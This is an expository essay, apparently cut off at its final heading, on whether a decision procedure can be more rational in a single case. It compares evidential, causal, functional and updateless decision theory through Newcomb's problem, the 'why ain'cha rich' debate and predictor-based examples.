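# What It Means for a Decision Procedure to Be More Rational in a Particular Case

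## Judging an act and judging the procedure behind it

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose among her options. Most decision theories are rules for ranking acts. A minority of theorists prefer to rank the rules, or the characters of the people who follow them, and judge each act by the rule or character behind it. The two approaches usually agree, but they can disagree about a single choice, even in ordinary cases.

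Suppose Ruth never signs for anything expensive on the day a seller offers it. She sleeps on it first, and over the years this habit has saved her from many bad purchases. One afternoon she views a flat at a good price with a clean survey. The estate agent tells her, truthfully, that another buyer will probably sign that evening, and she believes him. She goes home to sleep on it anyway and loses the flat. Given what she knew, waiting was a poor choice. But it came from a habit that has served her well, and she would be unwise to start signing on the spot every time instead. Anyone who calls Ruth rational or irrational has to say whether they mean her choice that afternoon or her habit.

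A case, or decision problem, consists of the available acts, the agent's information, the payoffs and how the environment sets them. An act is something the agent can do in the case, here signing or waiting. A policy assigns an act to every observation she might make. "Sign if the survey is clean, otherwise wait" is a policy, and so is "always wait". A disposition is an agent's standing tendency to act in a certain way, and others may detect it before she acts. A decision procedure is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and situation and returns an act. Two people can share a policy but differ in procedure if one worked it out by arithmetic and the other learned it from her mother.

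Under an act-level standard, we judge Ruth's choice by comparing the acts open to her that afternoon, and she chose badly. Under a procedure-level standard, we judge it by whether it comes from the procedure or policy that does best over a stated range of situations. It is not obvious that her choice meets this standard. The policy "Wait, unless another buyer is about to take it" would apparently have kept all the savings and also secured the flat, so her habit of waiting is the best policy only if allowing exceptions has drawbacks.

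William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) draws a related distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Checkmate is the criterion for winning at chess, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out early. Likewise, someone who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing may do better by following the rule "almost never lie" than by calculating the effects on wellbeing each time.

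### Expected utility and four theories of it

Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In this example, Ruth's utilities are equal to the pounds she gains or loses. She thinks there is a 95% chance that the flat is sound and buying it would leave her £20,000 better off, and a 5% chance that the survey missed a defect and buying it would leave her £60,000 worse off. If she waits, a builder friend will catch any defect, but there is only a 10% chance that the flat will still be for sale.

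Sign: 0.95 × 20,000 − 0.05 × 60,000 = 16,000

Wait: 0.10 × 0.95 × 20,000 = 1,900

The general formula, as given by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, is

EU(a) = Σ P(a → o; x) · U(o)

where a is an act, o an outcome, U(o) the utility of that outcome and x whatever the agent has observed. P(a → o; x) is the probability that o would come about in the hypothetical situation where she does a after observing x, and Σ adds up over all the outcomes. The rival theories all maximise something of this shape. They differ over how the agent should construct the hypothetical situation.

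Evidential decision theory (EDT) has her choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sum this up as choosing the act with the best news value. She maximises

E[U | A = a, X = x]

where E is the expected value by her own probabilities, U is the utility she ends up with, A is her act, X is her observation, and the bar means "given that".

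Causal decision theory (CDT) has her choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The formula changes in one place:

E[U | do(A = a), X = x]

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate do(A = a), the agent sets the act to a, recomputes everything causally downstream of it, and leaves everything else as it was. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes CDT as a sum over "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what she does. The agent weights each hypothesis by its unconditional probability, whereas an evidential decision theorist would use its probability given the act.

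This makes no difference for Ruth, because signing tells her nothing about the state of the flat. The theories disagree when an act is a symptom of something it does not cause. In the smoking lesion problem, an old example that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss in detail, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 and escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000. Suppose the agent thinks 60% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the lesion. Given that she smokes, her chance of cancer is 59.8% and her expected utility is 403,000. Given that she refrains, her chance of cancer is 10.8% and her expected utility is 892,000, so she refrains under simple EDT. Under CDT, the probability of the lesion is the same whichever act she considers, so smoking has the higher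 expected utility by exactly 1,000. Some defenders of EDT answer that an agent who has already noticed her craving learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking, so she can smoke under EDT too.

Functional decision theory (FDT) moves the intervention from the act to the function that produces it. The agent chooses the output of her decision function that would be best if every process computing that function gave the same output:

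E[U | do(F(x) = a)]

F is the function the agent implements to turn a situation into an act, and F(x) is its output on the observation x. The change matters when someone else is running or modelling the same function, as an accurate predictor might be. In the smoking lesion case, the lesion does neither, so the FDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares concede a gap in the theory. Logic determines what a function returns on a given input, so an agent who considers a different output has to imagine something logically impossible, and nobody has a settled method for working out what else would then be different.

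Updateless decision theory (UDT) has the agent follow the policy with the highest expected utility by her prior, meaning the probabilities she assigned before making any observation in the case. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the original version, which scored one output at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the revised version, which scores whole policies. In slightly simplified notation:

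EU(f) = Σ M(f, h) · U(h)

Here f is a policy, h is a complete history of the world, U(h) is its utility, and M(f, h) is the probability that h would be the history if the agent followed f. The sum runs over all histories. The agent finds the best f once, and on observing x she does f(x). The theory is called "updateless" because x does not appear in the sum. The FDT formula above is updateless in the same way, since x only determines which output to vary, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that ideally the agent would range over policies there too. Both are logical decision theories, which treat a choice as settling the output of a computation wherever that computation runs.

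### Why the best result in one case settles so little

Whether a choice was reasonable is a different question from how it turned out. Ruth would have lost £60,000 if she had signed and then found the defect, even though any adviser with her information would have backed signing. If she had waited and her friend had then found the defect, people might have praised her caution, but given what she knew, the chance of that was one in twenty.

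Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, stages the point as a conversation between two game-show contestants, one of whom went home much richer. They find that they cannot get far by comparing one player's winnings with another's, because either might have been lucky. Even to say that two players faced the same choice, the richer one suggests, they need the same options, the same evidence and probabilities, and the same values. She then proposes looking at long-run averages. If a player makes the same choice over and over, it becomes ever more likely that her average return is close to her expected return, and the luck washes out. (Her opponent accepts the averages, but not her way of comparing one player's with another's.)

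There is a short argument against calling one procedure more rational than another in a particular case because it does better there. Suppose the payoff depends only on the agent's act and the actual state of the world. At least one act, w, has a payoff at least as high as any other in that state. The rule "do w" ignores beliefs, goals and evidence, yet no other rule can do better in that case, since every rule has to return one of the same acts, and a rule that tosses a coin only averages their payoffs. If the flat has a defect, "always wait" is such a rule, and it can outscore the most careful weighing of the survey even if its follower took it from a horoscope.

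Replacing actual payoffs with expected ones gives the correct verdict on Ruth's act, since signing was reasonable, but it still doesn't distinguish between procedures that lead her to sign. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a joke theory, "alphabetical decision theory", under which the agent picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. "Sign" comes before "wait", so under this theory Ruth would sign and score an expected 16,000, exactly what she would have scored by working through CDT. We can distinguish the two procedures only by comparing their scores in other cases.

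### Judging by information, by a class of cases, or by the prior

There are three common repairs, and they are easy to run together.

One option is to judge the act by the agent's information. Signing is the better act because it has the higher expected utility given what Ruth knew, whatever the builder later finds. This keeps luck out of the judgment, and it is the natural standard for anyone who thinks that rationality is a property of acts. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, turns it into an imaginary experiment. He stipulates that the agent's probabilities match the real chances and that she can calculate without limit, then works out the average result. The experimenter can vary the act and hold constant everything causally independent of it, or she can vary the decision theory that the agent uses. Greene thinks much of the dispute between decision theorists is about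 which of these to vary, and he leans toward varying the theory.

Another repair is to judge a procedure over a class of cases. A procedure can respond only to what the agent can tell apart, which rules out the old trick of winning everywhere with a long list of the form "in case 1 do this, in case 2 do that". Take a hundred flats that look exactly like Ruth's, 95 of them sound and 5 defective. No rule based on her information can have her sign for the sound ones and wait on the others. Signing for all of them earns £1,600,000, or £16,000 a flat; waiting on all of them earns £190,000, or £1,900 a flat. The per-flat figures are her two expected utilities. Judging by the class and judging by her information therefore give the same result when the class consists of cases she cannot tell apart, weighted by their probabilities.

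Comparing procedures over a wider class of cases requires someone to choose which cases to include and how to weight them. MacAskill argues that which procedure serves a person best depends on what her world is like. In a world that burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, he would hope that his child adopted anything else. He adds that the best procedure for a human brain would be a collection of rough heuristics that resembles none of the theories. Greene excludes cases that reward or punish people for holding a particular decision theory, but still suspects that no theory comes out best in every remaining case. Jesse Clifton and a co-author argue more generally that principles requiring a procedure to "perform well" give little guidance until someone adds substantive assumptions. Although any such comparison is relative to the class chosen, it can still be informative,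 since a procedure that chooses alphabetically does badly over almost any class worth considering.

The remaining repair is to judge the agent's policy by her prior, which is UDT's standard. MacAskill objects that this seems to tell her to ignore evidence. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and now knows she prefers hummus. Her prior favours avocado, but she should obviously take the hummus. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends UDT, replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay that the prior is used to score policies, and a policy can depend on what she learns. If the prior gave avocado a 70% chance of being her favourite, and her favourite is worth 10 and the other sandwich 4, then "always avocado" scores 8.2 by the prior and "whichever I turn out to prefer" scores 10. Dai had made a similar point about forecasting draws from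 an urn of five red and five white balls. The best plan made in advance gives the same forecasts as a person who updates as she goes.

Demski has the stronger argument about the sandwich. The standards conflict only when what the agent would do after one observation affects what she gets after another. For those cases, Demski adds that a decision problem should specify how agents predictably come to face it, and that the probabilities from that set-up should be used. MacAskill does not find the prior a compelling measure for choosing between theories. This objection has some merit, because a policy can be optimal under a foolish prior.

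### From a good procedure to a rational act

Someone may accept that Ruth's habit is a good one and still deny that this makes her choice that afternoon any more rational. David Gauthier, whose view Greene discusses, held in the 1980s that if a disposition is rational to adopt, acting on it is rational too. MacAskill thinks this inference is unnecessary. He would assess acts, dispositions and people separately, each by its expected effects, and say that the act was irrational but came from a rational disposition. He sees no paradox in this, because no single thing is both rational and irrational. Chrisoula Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines arguments that start from the value of a deliberative procedure and conclude that a rational agent can follow it against her present preferences. A more recent essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment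 theory”* (2026), offers a kind of compromise by treating updateless theorists' advice as advice about keeping faith with one's past self, which doesn't change the theory of rational choice.

### Fixed, adaptive and adversarial environments

How good Ruth's habit is depends on how sellers respond to it. A fixed environment is one whose state stays constant when we ask how another act or agent would have done. The weather is the usual example: it would have rained whether or not she took an umbrella. In an adaptive environment, we have to work out the state afresh for each agent or policy that we compare. If the environment responds so as to lower the agent's payoff, it is adversarial as well. (Researchers in online learning, the study of algorithms that choose repeatedly and learn from the results, use "adversary" more loosely, for whatever sets the payoffs. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*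 (2018) has the weather as an "oblivious" adversary and rival traders in the stock market as an adaptive one.)

Suppose that Ruth has had 39 other offers in her life, and that signing on the spot would have cost her £2,000 each time. If sellers act the same way whatever her policy is, making an exception for rival buyers beats her strict habit by £14,100, the difference between signing and waiting on the flat. But if the sellers know that she makes exceptions, all 39 of them invent a rival buyer, she signs every time, and she loses £78,000. The exception then leaves her £63,900 worse off overall than the strict habit. She could believe the estate agent that afternoon partly because nobody who knew of her strict habit had any reason to lie to her about rivals.

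The online-learning literature has a name for each calculation. External regret compares a player's result with what the best fixed policy would have earned against the moves the adversary actually made. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that this comparison is odd when the adversary adapts, because it holds the adversary's moves fixed even though different moves by the player could have changed them. They propose policy regret, which includes how the adversary would have reacted to those different moves. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) treats policy regret as the natural benchmark against opponents who adapt.

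Policy regret is also a demanding standard. Arora and colleagues proved that against an unrestricted adaptive adversary, no algorithm that sees only the payoffs of its own choices can guarantee that its average policy regret per round shrinks to zero. Such a guarantee is possible if the adversary remembers only a limited number of recent rounds. The learner repeats the same choice for a block of rounds longer than the adversary's memory, so that the adversary's response settles down and the learner can see what the choice is worth. With a fixed set of options, total policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than T to the power of two thirds.

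None of this makes Ruth's waiting rational as an act. If signing that afternoon would have taught other sellers to lie to her, that is an ordinary effect of signing, and she can count it under CDT. If nobody would have heard about it, signing was still the better act, however useful her reputation. Cases are harder when a predictor reads the agent's disposition before she acts, forecasts her choice, and sets the payoffs by that forecast. The environment is fixed if we ask how a different act would have done once the forecast is made, but adaptive if we ask how a different sort of agent would have done, because the predictor would have made a different forecast.

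## Newcomb's problem: does getting richer show better choosing?

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case with such a predictor. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and she keeps whatever she takes. Yesterday a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. He is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. She knows all this, cares only about the money, and will never play again. Robert Nozick published the first discussion of the problem in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about what she should do.

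| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing starts from what people in each group take home on average:

One-boxers: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two-boxers: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 990 + 10,010 = 11,000

Under EDT these are the expected utilities of the two acts, so she takes one box. She would do the same with a much less accurate predictor. If his accuracy is R, the expected utility is 1,000,000R for one-boxing and 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R) for two-boxing, so one-boxing has the higher expected utility whenever R is above 0.5005.

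The case for two-boxing starts from the fact that the predictor has already either put the million in the opaque box or left it empty. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets the agent $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets her $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every state, and her choice has no effect on which state she is in. If p is her probability that the million is there, then under CDT one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so she takes both whatever p is. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, she will hope the agent takes both.

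FDT agrees with EDT here, but for a different reason. If the predictor works by modelling the agent's decision function, that function's output determines both his prediction and her choice.

### The taunt as an argument

One-boxers put the averages to two-boxers as a taunt: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Arif Ahmed and Huw Price gave a careful version of the argument in 2012, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out in steps. They come to this:

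1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone who faces the problem to the foreseeably worse option.
5. If everyone knows that an option does better on average, it is rational to choose it, so CDT is wrong.

Two-boxers understand the set-up and accept the arithmetic in step 1, but they reject step 5. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that this step can easily assume the conclusion. Maximising the average return is exactly what EDT requires, so nobody who doubts EDT will accept as a premise that she ought to do it. Wells thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers end up richer, and this is best explained by their choosing more rationally. Two-boxers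 then have to find a better explanation.

### Riches reserved for the irrational

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. The riches "were reserved for the irrational". He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had likewise concluded in 1978 that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and pays richly for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since the payment comes before the choice and the choice doesn't cause it.

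Wells describes a case in which hardly anyone would say that the richer player chooses better. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque one if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always makes $1,000. Blue gets far richer despite leaving $1,000 behind every month, while Green takes all the money available. Wells thinks that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans players' brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, this property explains one-boxers' riches just as blue eyes explain Blue's.

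In the eye-colour case, players know the colour of their own eyes, so Blue learns nothing about the opaque box by choosing. An evidential reasoner in Blue's place would therefore take both boxes, as Wells notes in a footnote. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent's choice is her best evidence about her scan, so an evidential reasoner can agree with Wells about Blue and Green and still one-box.

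Lewis had hoped both sides would accept his moral that a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be. He found that one-boxers don't have to agree. Imagine that the predictor announces he will leave the million only for players he expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, then taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, which makes one-boxing rational. If it is two-boxing, the same reasoning makes two-boxing rational. If the two acts tie, neither is irrational, so he never leaves the million. But then two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so they don't tie. All three cases lead to a contradiction, so he can't do what he announced. He could enrich people who are irrational under EDT only by surprising them, and nothing in Newcomb's problem surprises the players. Lewis concluded, with regret,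 that the two sides were at a standoff.

### Which players faced the same choice?

The two sides disagree about which players to compare. Both can accept that a comparison of winnings is fair only if the players' circumstances are alike, apart from their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. Two-boxers read "make a difference to" causally, so they compare only players whose opaque boxes have the same contents. Among those players, the ones who take both boxes always finish $1,000 ahead. One-boxers read the phrase evidentially, so they let the contents vary with the choice, and players who take one box then finish $979,000 ahead on average. Each comparison is fair if the theory behind it is correct, so neither can be used to argue against someone who rejects that theory.

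Schwarz (2021), in *Why ain'cha rich?*, reaches a similar result in discussing Ahmed's 2014 book defending EDT. Ahmed counts two players as facing the same choice if they have the same information. He needs a rule like this because, if both boxes are transparent, even evidential reasoners take both and end up poorer than people who leave the thousand behind. Schwarz counts players as facing the same choice if everything relevant outside their control is the same, including what is in the boxes. He admits that he can't justify this without begging the question, but thinks that Ahmed is no better placed. He also compares the statistics to the fact that everyone who flies first class is rich, which leads nobody to conclude that buying a first-class ticket is a way to get rich.

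Schwarz grants that anyone who could decide, before the predictor makes his forecast, whether to be a one-boxer should decide to be one, and he says everyone agrees about this. With a 99% accurate predictor, being a one-boxer rather than a two-boxer is worth $979,000 on average, and a causal reasoner can count that gain as an effect of the decision. So the taunt succeeds as a criticism of the procedure two-boxers have when the predictor examines them. The predictor pays anyone he expects to one-box, whatever her reasons, so he isn't simply penalising a theory he dislikes. The taunt succeeds as a criticism of what two-boxers do once the boxes are in front of them only if a good procedure makes the acts it leads to rational, and average winnings can't establish that.

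Two-boxers often argue that they never had the opportunity to get the million. In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) calls this the opportunity defence and constructs a case meant to defeat it. He adapts Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments about free will, in which a man called Black is ready to stop Jones from doing something but never has to intervene. In Ahmed's version, Jones can press button M, which pays nothing by itself, or button O, which pays $1,000. A chip in his brain can detect a neural state that always occurs shortly before a decision to press M, and sometimes before a decision to press O. If the chip detects it, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. Jones knows all this. The state never occurs, and he presses O and gets $1,000.

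Pressing M corresponds to one-boxing, and Black has made sure nobody can press it without getting the million. So if Jones could have pressed M, Ahmed argues, he could have had the million. The argument applies only to people who think that Frankfurt's Black takes away Jones's alternatives without ever acting. Even they might answer that the neural state was already absent when Jones chose, and that without it he either couldn't have pressed M or would have got nothing for it. Ahmed finds it hard to deny that Jones could have pressed M, since nobody was stopping him. But the two sides still disagree about what to hold fixed.

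### When the evidential reasoner ends up poorer

A better test might give causal and evidential reasoners the same chances and see who ends up richer. Frank Arntzenius proposed one in 2008, and Wells works through it in an appendix. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, the agent must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose.

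If he tells her she will win, then under EDT a bet on the Yankees is worth $1 and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If he tells her she will lose, they are worth −$2 and −$1. Either way she bets on the Red Sox, and over the series she averages 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.70 a game. A causal reasoner who stays 90% confident that the Yankees will win bets on them every time and averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +$0.70.

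Ahmed and Price object that the comparison mixes two points of view. Before the agent hears the prediction, she expects bets on the Red Sox to do worse, but if she follows EDT, she wouldn't make them at that point. After she hears it, she bets on the Red Sox, and among people who have heard the same thing, those who bet on the Red Sox do better. They win $2 where the others win $1, or lose $1 where the others lose $2. So she never chooses an option that she expects to do worse. Schwarz replies that judging her by her expected payoff at the moment of choice, using probabilities conditional on her act, assumes EDT. He thinks that someone who finds the long-run record impressive in Newcomb's problem ought to find it impressive here too.

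Wells finds a fault on the causal side of the comparison too. Suppose the agent hears that she will lose her bet. The Yankees will then win if and only if she bets on the Red Sox, so her probability for a Yankees win must equal her probability that she will bet on the Red Sox. Under CDT she bets on the Yankees only if she thinks them more than two-thirds likely to win. She must therefore think she is more than two-thirds likely to bet on the Red Sox, which she can't if she knows that she follows CDT and that following it means betting on the Yankees. Only a causal reasoner with no opinion about what she will do makes the steady profit of 70 cents a game.

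Wells's own problem avoids this difficulty. It relies on the fact that an agent who follows EDT will sometimes pay not to learn something. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem must pay a fee unless she looks into the opaque box before choosing. If she looked, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and people who take both usually find the opaque one empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an evidential reasoner would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. She would still be no poorer on average than a causal reasoner, because the predictor usually leaves her the million.

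In Newcomb Coin Toss, Wells takes this advantage away. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, either for free or for $3,000. Paying gets her nothing extra, so without further information, taking the box for free is worth $1,000 on average and buying it is worth −$2,000. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy. If the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns a light on. If it contains the bill and he expects her to buy, he turns the light off. In the other two cases, he tosses another coin to decide. The agent may look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

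Assume that the predictor is perfect, and suppose an evidential reasoner sees that the light is on. If she buys, he must have expected her to buy, and in that case the light is on only if the box contains the cheque, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, he must have expected that. The light would then be on every time there was a cheque and half the time there was a bill, so the chance of a cheque is 2/3 and she can expect 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000 = $2,667. The same reasoning with the light off gives the second row:

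| Expected payoff under EDT | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

So she buys the box whatever the light shows. She can foresee this before she looks, and buying the box is then worth −$2,000 to her. If she instead pays $2,000 not to see the light and then takes the box for free, she averages −$1,000 overall, so she pays to avoid the light. A causal reasoner takes the box for free whatever the light shows, because paying $3,000 can't change what is inside it. She has no reason to avoid the light, and she averages +$1,000. Wells gets the same choices with a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

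The coin gives each player the cheque half the time, before the predictor arrives. The evidential reasoner therefore can't say, as two-boxers do, that her rival had more money in front of her. Wells concludes that the evidential reasoner is poor because she chooses badly, and he gives up EDT. An evidential reasoner might instead blame her inability to commit in advance. If she could settle both choices at the start, she would keep her $2,000 and take the box for free. Wells answers that the causal reasoner can't commit in advance either, and still makes money.

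Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. He derives four possible problems from the example and argues that evidential reasoners do at least as well as causal reasoners in each. He adds a case in which causal reasoners have the same opportunities as evidential reasoners and end up poorer. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's complaint is that the two players have different evidence at the first stage, since one knows that she will later follow EDT and the other that she will follow CDT. Weatherson doubts that a one-boxer can consistently make this complaint, since the players in Newcomb's problem also disagree about what is probably in the opaque box because they expect to make different choices.

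The figures partly support Ahmed. Each of the evidential reasoner's decisions, taken alone, looks good by her own standard. When the light is on, buyers gain $3,000 and people who take the box for free average $2,667. When she pays to avoid the light, she saves $1,000 compared with looking and then buying. She does worse only over the two decisions together, because she follows a procedure that she would gladly have exchanged for CDT beforehand. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem also follow a procedure they would gladly have exchanged beforehand. An agent who settled her whole policy in advance, as under UDT, would get the better result in both cases. She would average $990,000 by one-boxing and $1,000 by taking Wells's box for free.

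### Wealth created and wealth held

The two contestants in Gallow's dialogue look for a connection between rationality and money that doesn't depend on total takings. The two-boxer first tries to equalise their opportunities by asking how her rival's choice would have done against the boxes she faced. In Newcomb's problem, this test favours two-boxing, as she wants. But it rules out both choices in a game with a black door and a white door, where a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever door he expects the player not to choose. A player who always takes black averages $20, and white would have averaged $80 against the same placements. The same is true with the colours reversed, so by this test both choices are irrational. She then tries choosing a door at random, but her calculation works only if the predictor can't foresee the result, and she has no reason to think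 that.

She ends up giving up on equal opportunities and counting only the money that a choice adds. In each state of the world K, this is the payoff of the act A minus the payoff that the alternative B would have had in the same state. She averages it using the probabilities given the act:

Σ P(K | A) · [V(A, K) − V(B, K)]

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, whether or not the million is there. With the doors, each choice loses $60, so she may take either. She compares the one-boxer to an heir to a fortune, whose wisdom as an investor we judge by what he did with the money rather than by how rich he is.

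The one-boxer's best reply is a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the player to take Y, and otherwise nothing. Taking X gives $10 on average when Y would have given $20, so it loses $10. Taking Y gives $20 when X would have given $90 on average, so it loses $70. By the two-boxer's measure she has to take X, even though people who take Y end up with twice as much on average. She accepts this and replies that rational people create wealth over the long run but the world can still leave them poor, which doesn't persuade the one-boxer.

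The proposal gives causal reasoners a better reply than saying that the predictor rigged the game. It lets them connect rationality with money in any two-option case, including cases like the doors, where no option dominates. However, it compares two acts in the same state, so it holds the prediction fixed while the act varies. One-boxers object to that, so the proposal makes the causal position more precise without giving them a reason to change their minds.

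Weatherson uses Gallow's theory to show how little total takings prove. In his game, a demon predicts the player's strategy almost perfectly. A fair coin lands where only the player can see it, she says "Up" or "Down", and the demon, having heard her, guesses how it landed. On heads she does better by saying "Up" whatever the demon does. On tails her average payoffs, in units of utility, are these:

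| Player's choice on tails | Demon expected "Up" on tails | Demon expected "Down" on tails |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| "Down" | 22 | 44 |

Under EDT, she compares 34 with 44 on tails and says "Down". She says "Up" on heads, so the demon can always tell from her answer how the coin landed. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. By Gallow's measure, "Up" on tails adds 12 to what the alternative would have given her and "Down" adds only 4, so she says "Up" on tails as well. The demon then learns nothing from her answer and has to guess at random. If he guesses wrong on heads, she gets 400, which raises her overall average to 127.

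The 400 doesn't affect her decision on tails, the only place where the theories disagree. If it were less than 60, the evidential reasoner would be richer, although both players would reason exactly as before. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently appeal to average riches. He leaves open whether defenders of theories such as FDT can, and says he has other objections to those theories.

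### How the predictor does it

The usual descriptions of Newcomb's problem leave the predictor's method vague. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the right choice depends on that method. He begins with a predictor who could exist today. This predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts such as their education, height and brain volume, and runs sham versions of the game to find out what proportion of each category one-boxes. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, he will be right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. That is far above 50.05%, the accuracy beyond which EDT recommends one-boxing while CDT still recommends two-boxing.

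This works as a Newcomb problem only if the agent can't deduce the forecast. Suppose she knows that the predictor asks people only whether they study philosophy, that she has told him she does, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can then infer that the opaque box is empty, so even an evidential reasoner would take both. Neal shows that her choice can remain informative about the forecast if she doesn't know which category she is in, or knows nothing that distinguishes one category from another.

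Neal would take both boxes against a predictor of this kind. The choice and the forecast are correlated because they have common causes, such as upbringing and habits of thought, much as smoking and cancer are correlated in the smoking lesion problem because a lesion causes both. Someone who abstained could ask a smoker with cancer why he is dying if he's so smart, and the smoker could fairly reply that he is dying because he has the lesion.

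Neal also describes an impersonal version of the problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population. He fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population one-box, and nobody's if most of them two-box. The players know the size of the majority, but not which way it goes. As an illustration, take two towns with 100 players each and an 80% majority in both:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
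|---|---|---|
| Town where most one-box | 80 players, $1,000,000 each | 20 players, $1,001,000 each |
| Town where most two-box | 20 players, $0 each | 80 players, $1,000 each |
| Average over both towns | $800,000 | $201,000 |

In each town the two-boxers are $1,000 richer than their one-boxing neighbours. Across both towns combined, the one-boxers are much richer on average, because most of them live where the boxes are full. A player who thinks she is typical and doesn't know which town she is in one-boxes under EDT, for an expected $800,000. She can defend using the combined averages because she doesn't know her town. But it is hard to believe that one-boxers are rich because they choose well when their two-boxing neighbours are even richer.

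Neal thinks that sorting people into categories could never produce nearly perfect forecasts. To be right 99.99% of the time, he argues, a predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail, which nobody can do at present. Neal assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. An agent thinking about the boxes then can't tell whether she is the person or the simulation. If she is the person, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty, so one-boxing gains the person $1,000,000. With an even chance of being either, the advantage of one-boxing under CDT is

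½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500

and a causal reasoner takes one box. This assumes that the simulation cares what the person gets. If it didn't, its choice would make no difference to anything it valued. The agent should then choose as if she were the person, and under CDT she would take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who can't be sure which of the two she is.

If he is right, the strong intuition in favour of one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor doesn't support EDT over CDT, since both lead to one-boxing there. The predictor's method matters under FDT as well. A predictor who simulates the agent runs her decision function, but one who relies on her height and education does not. In the second case, she would seem to have no reason to leave the thousand behind, unless the people in the predictor's records were choosing by much the same function as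 hers.

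## Parfit's hitchhiker: one irrational choice from a rational disposition

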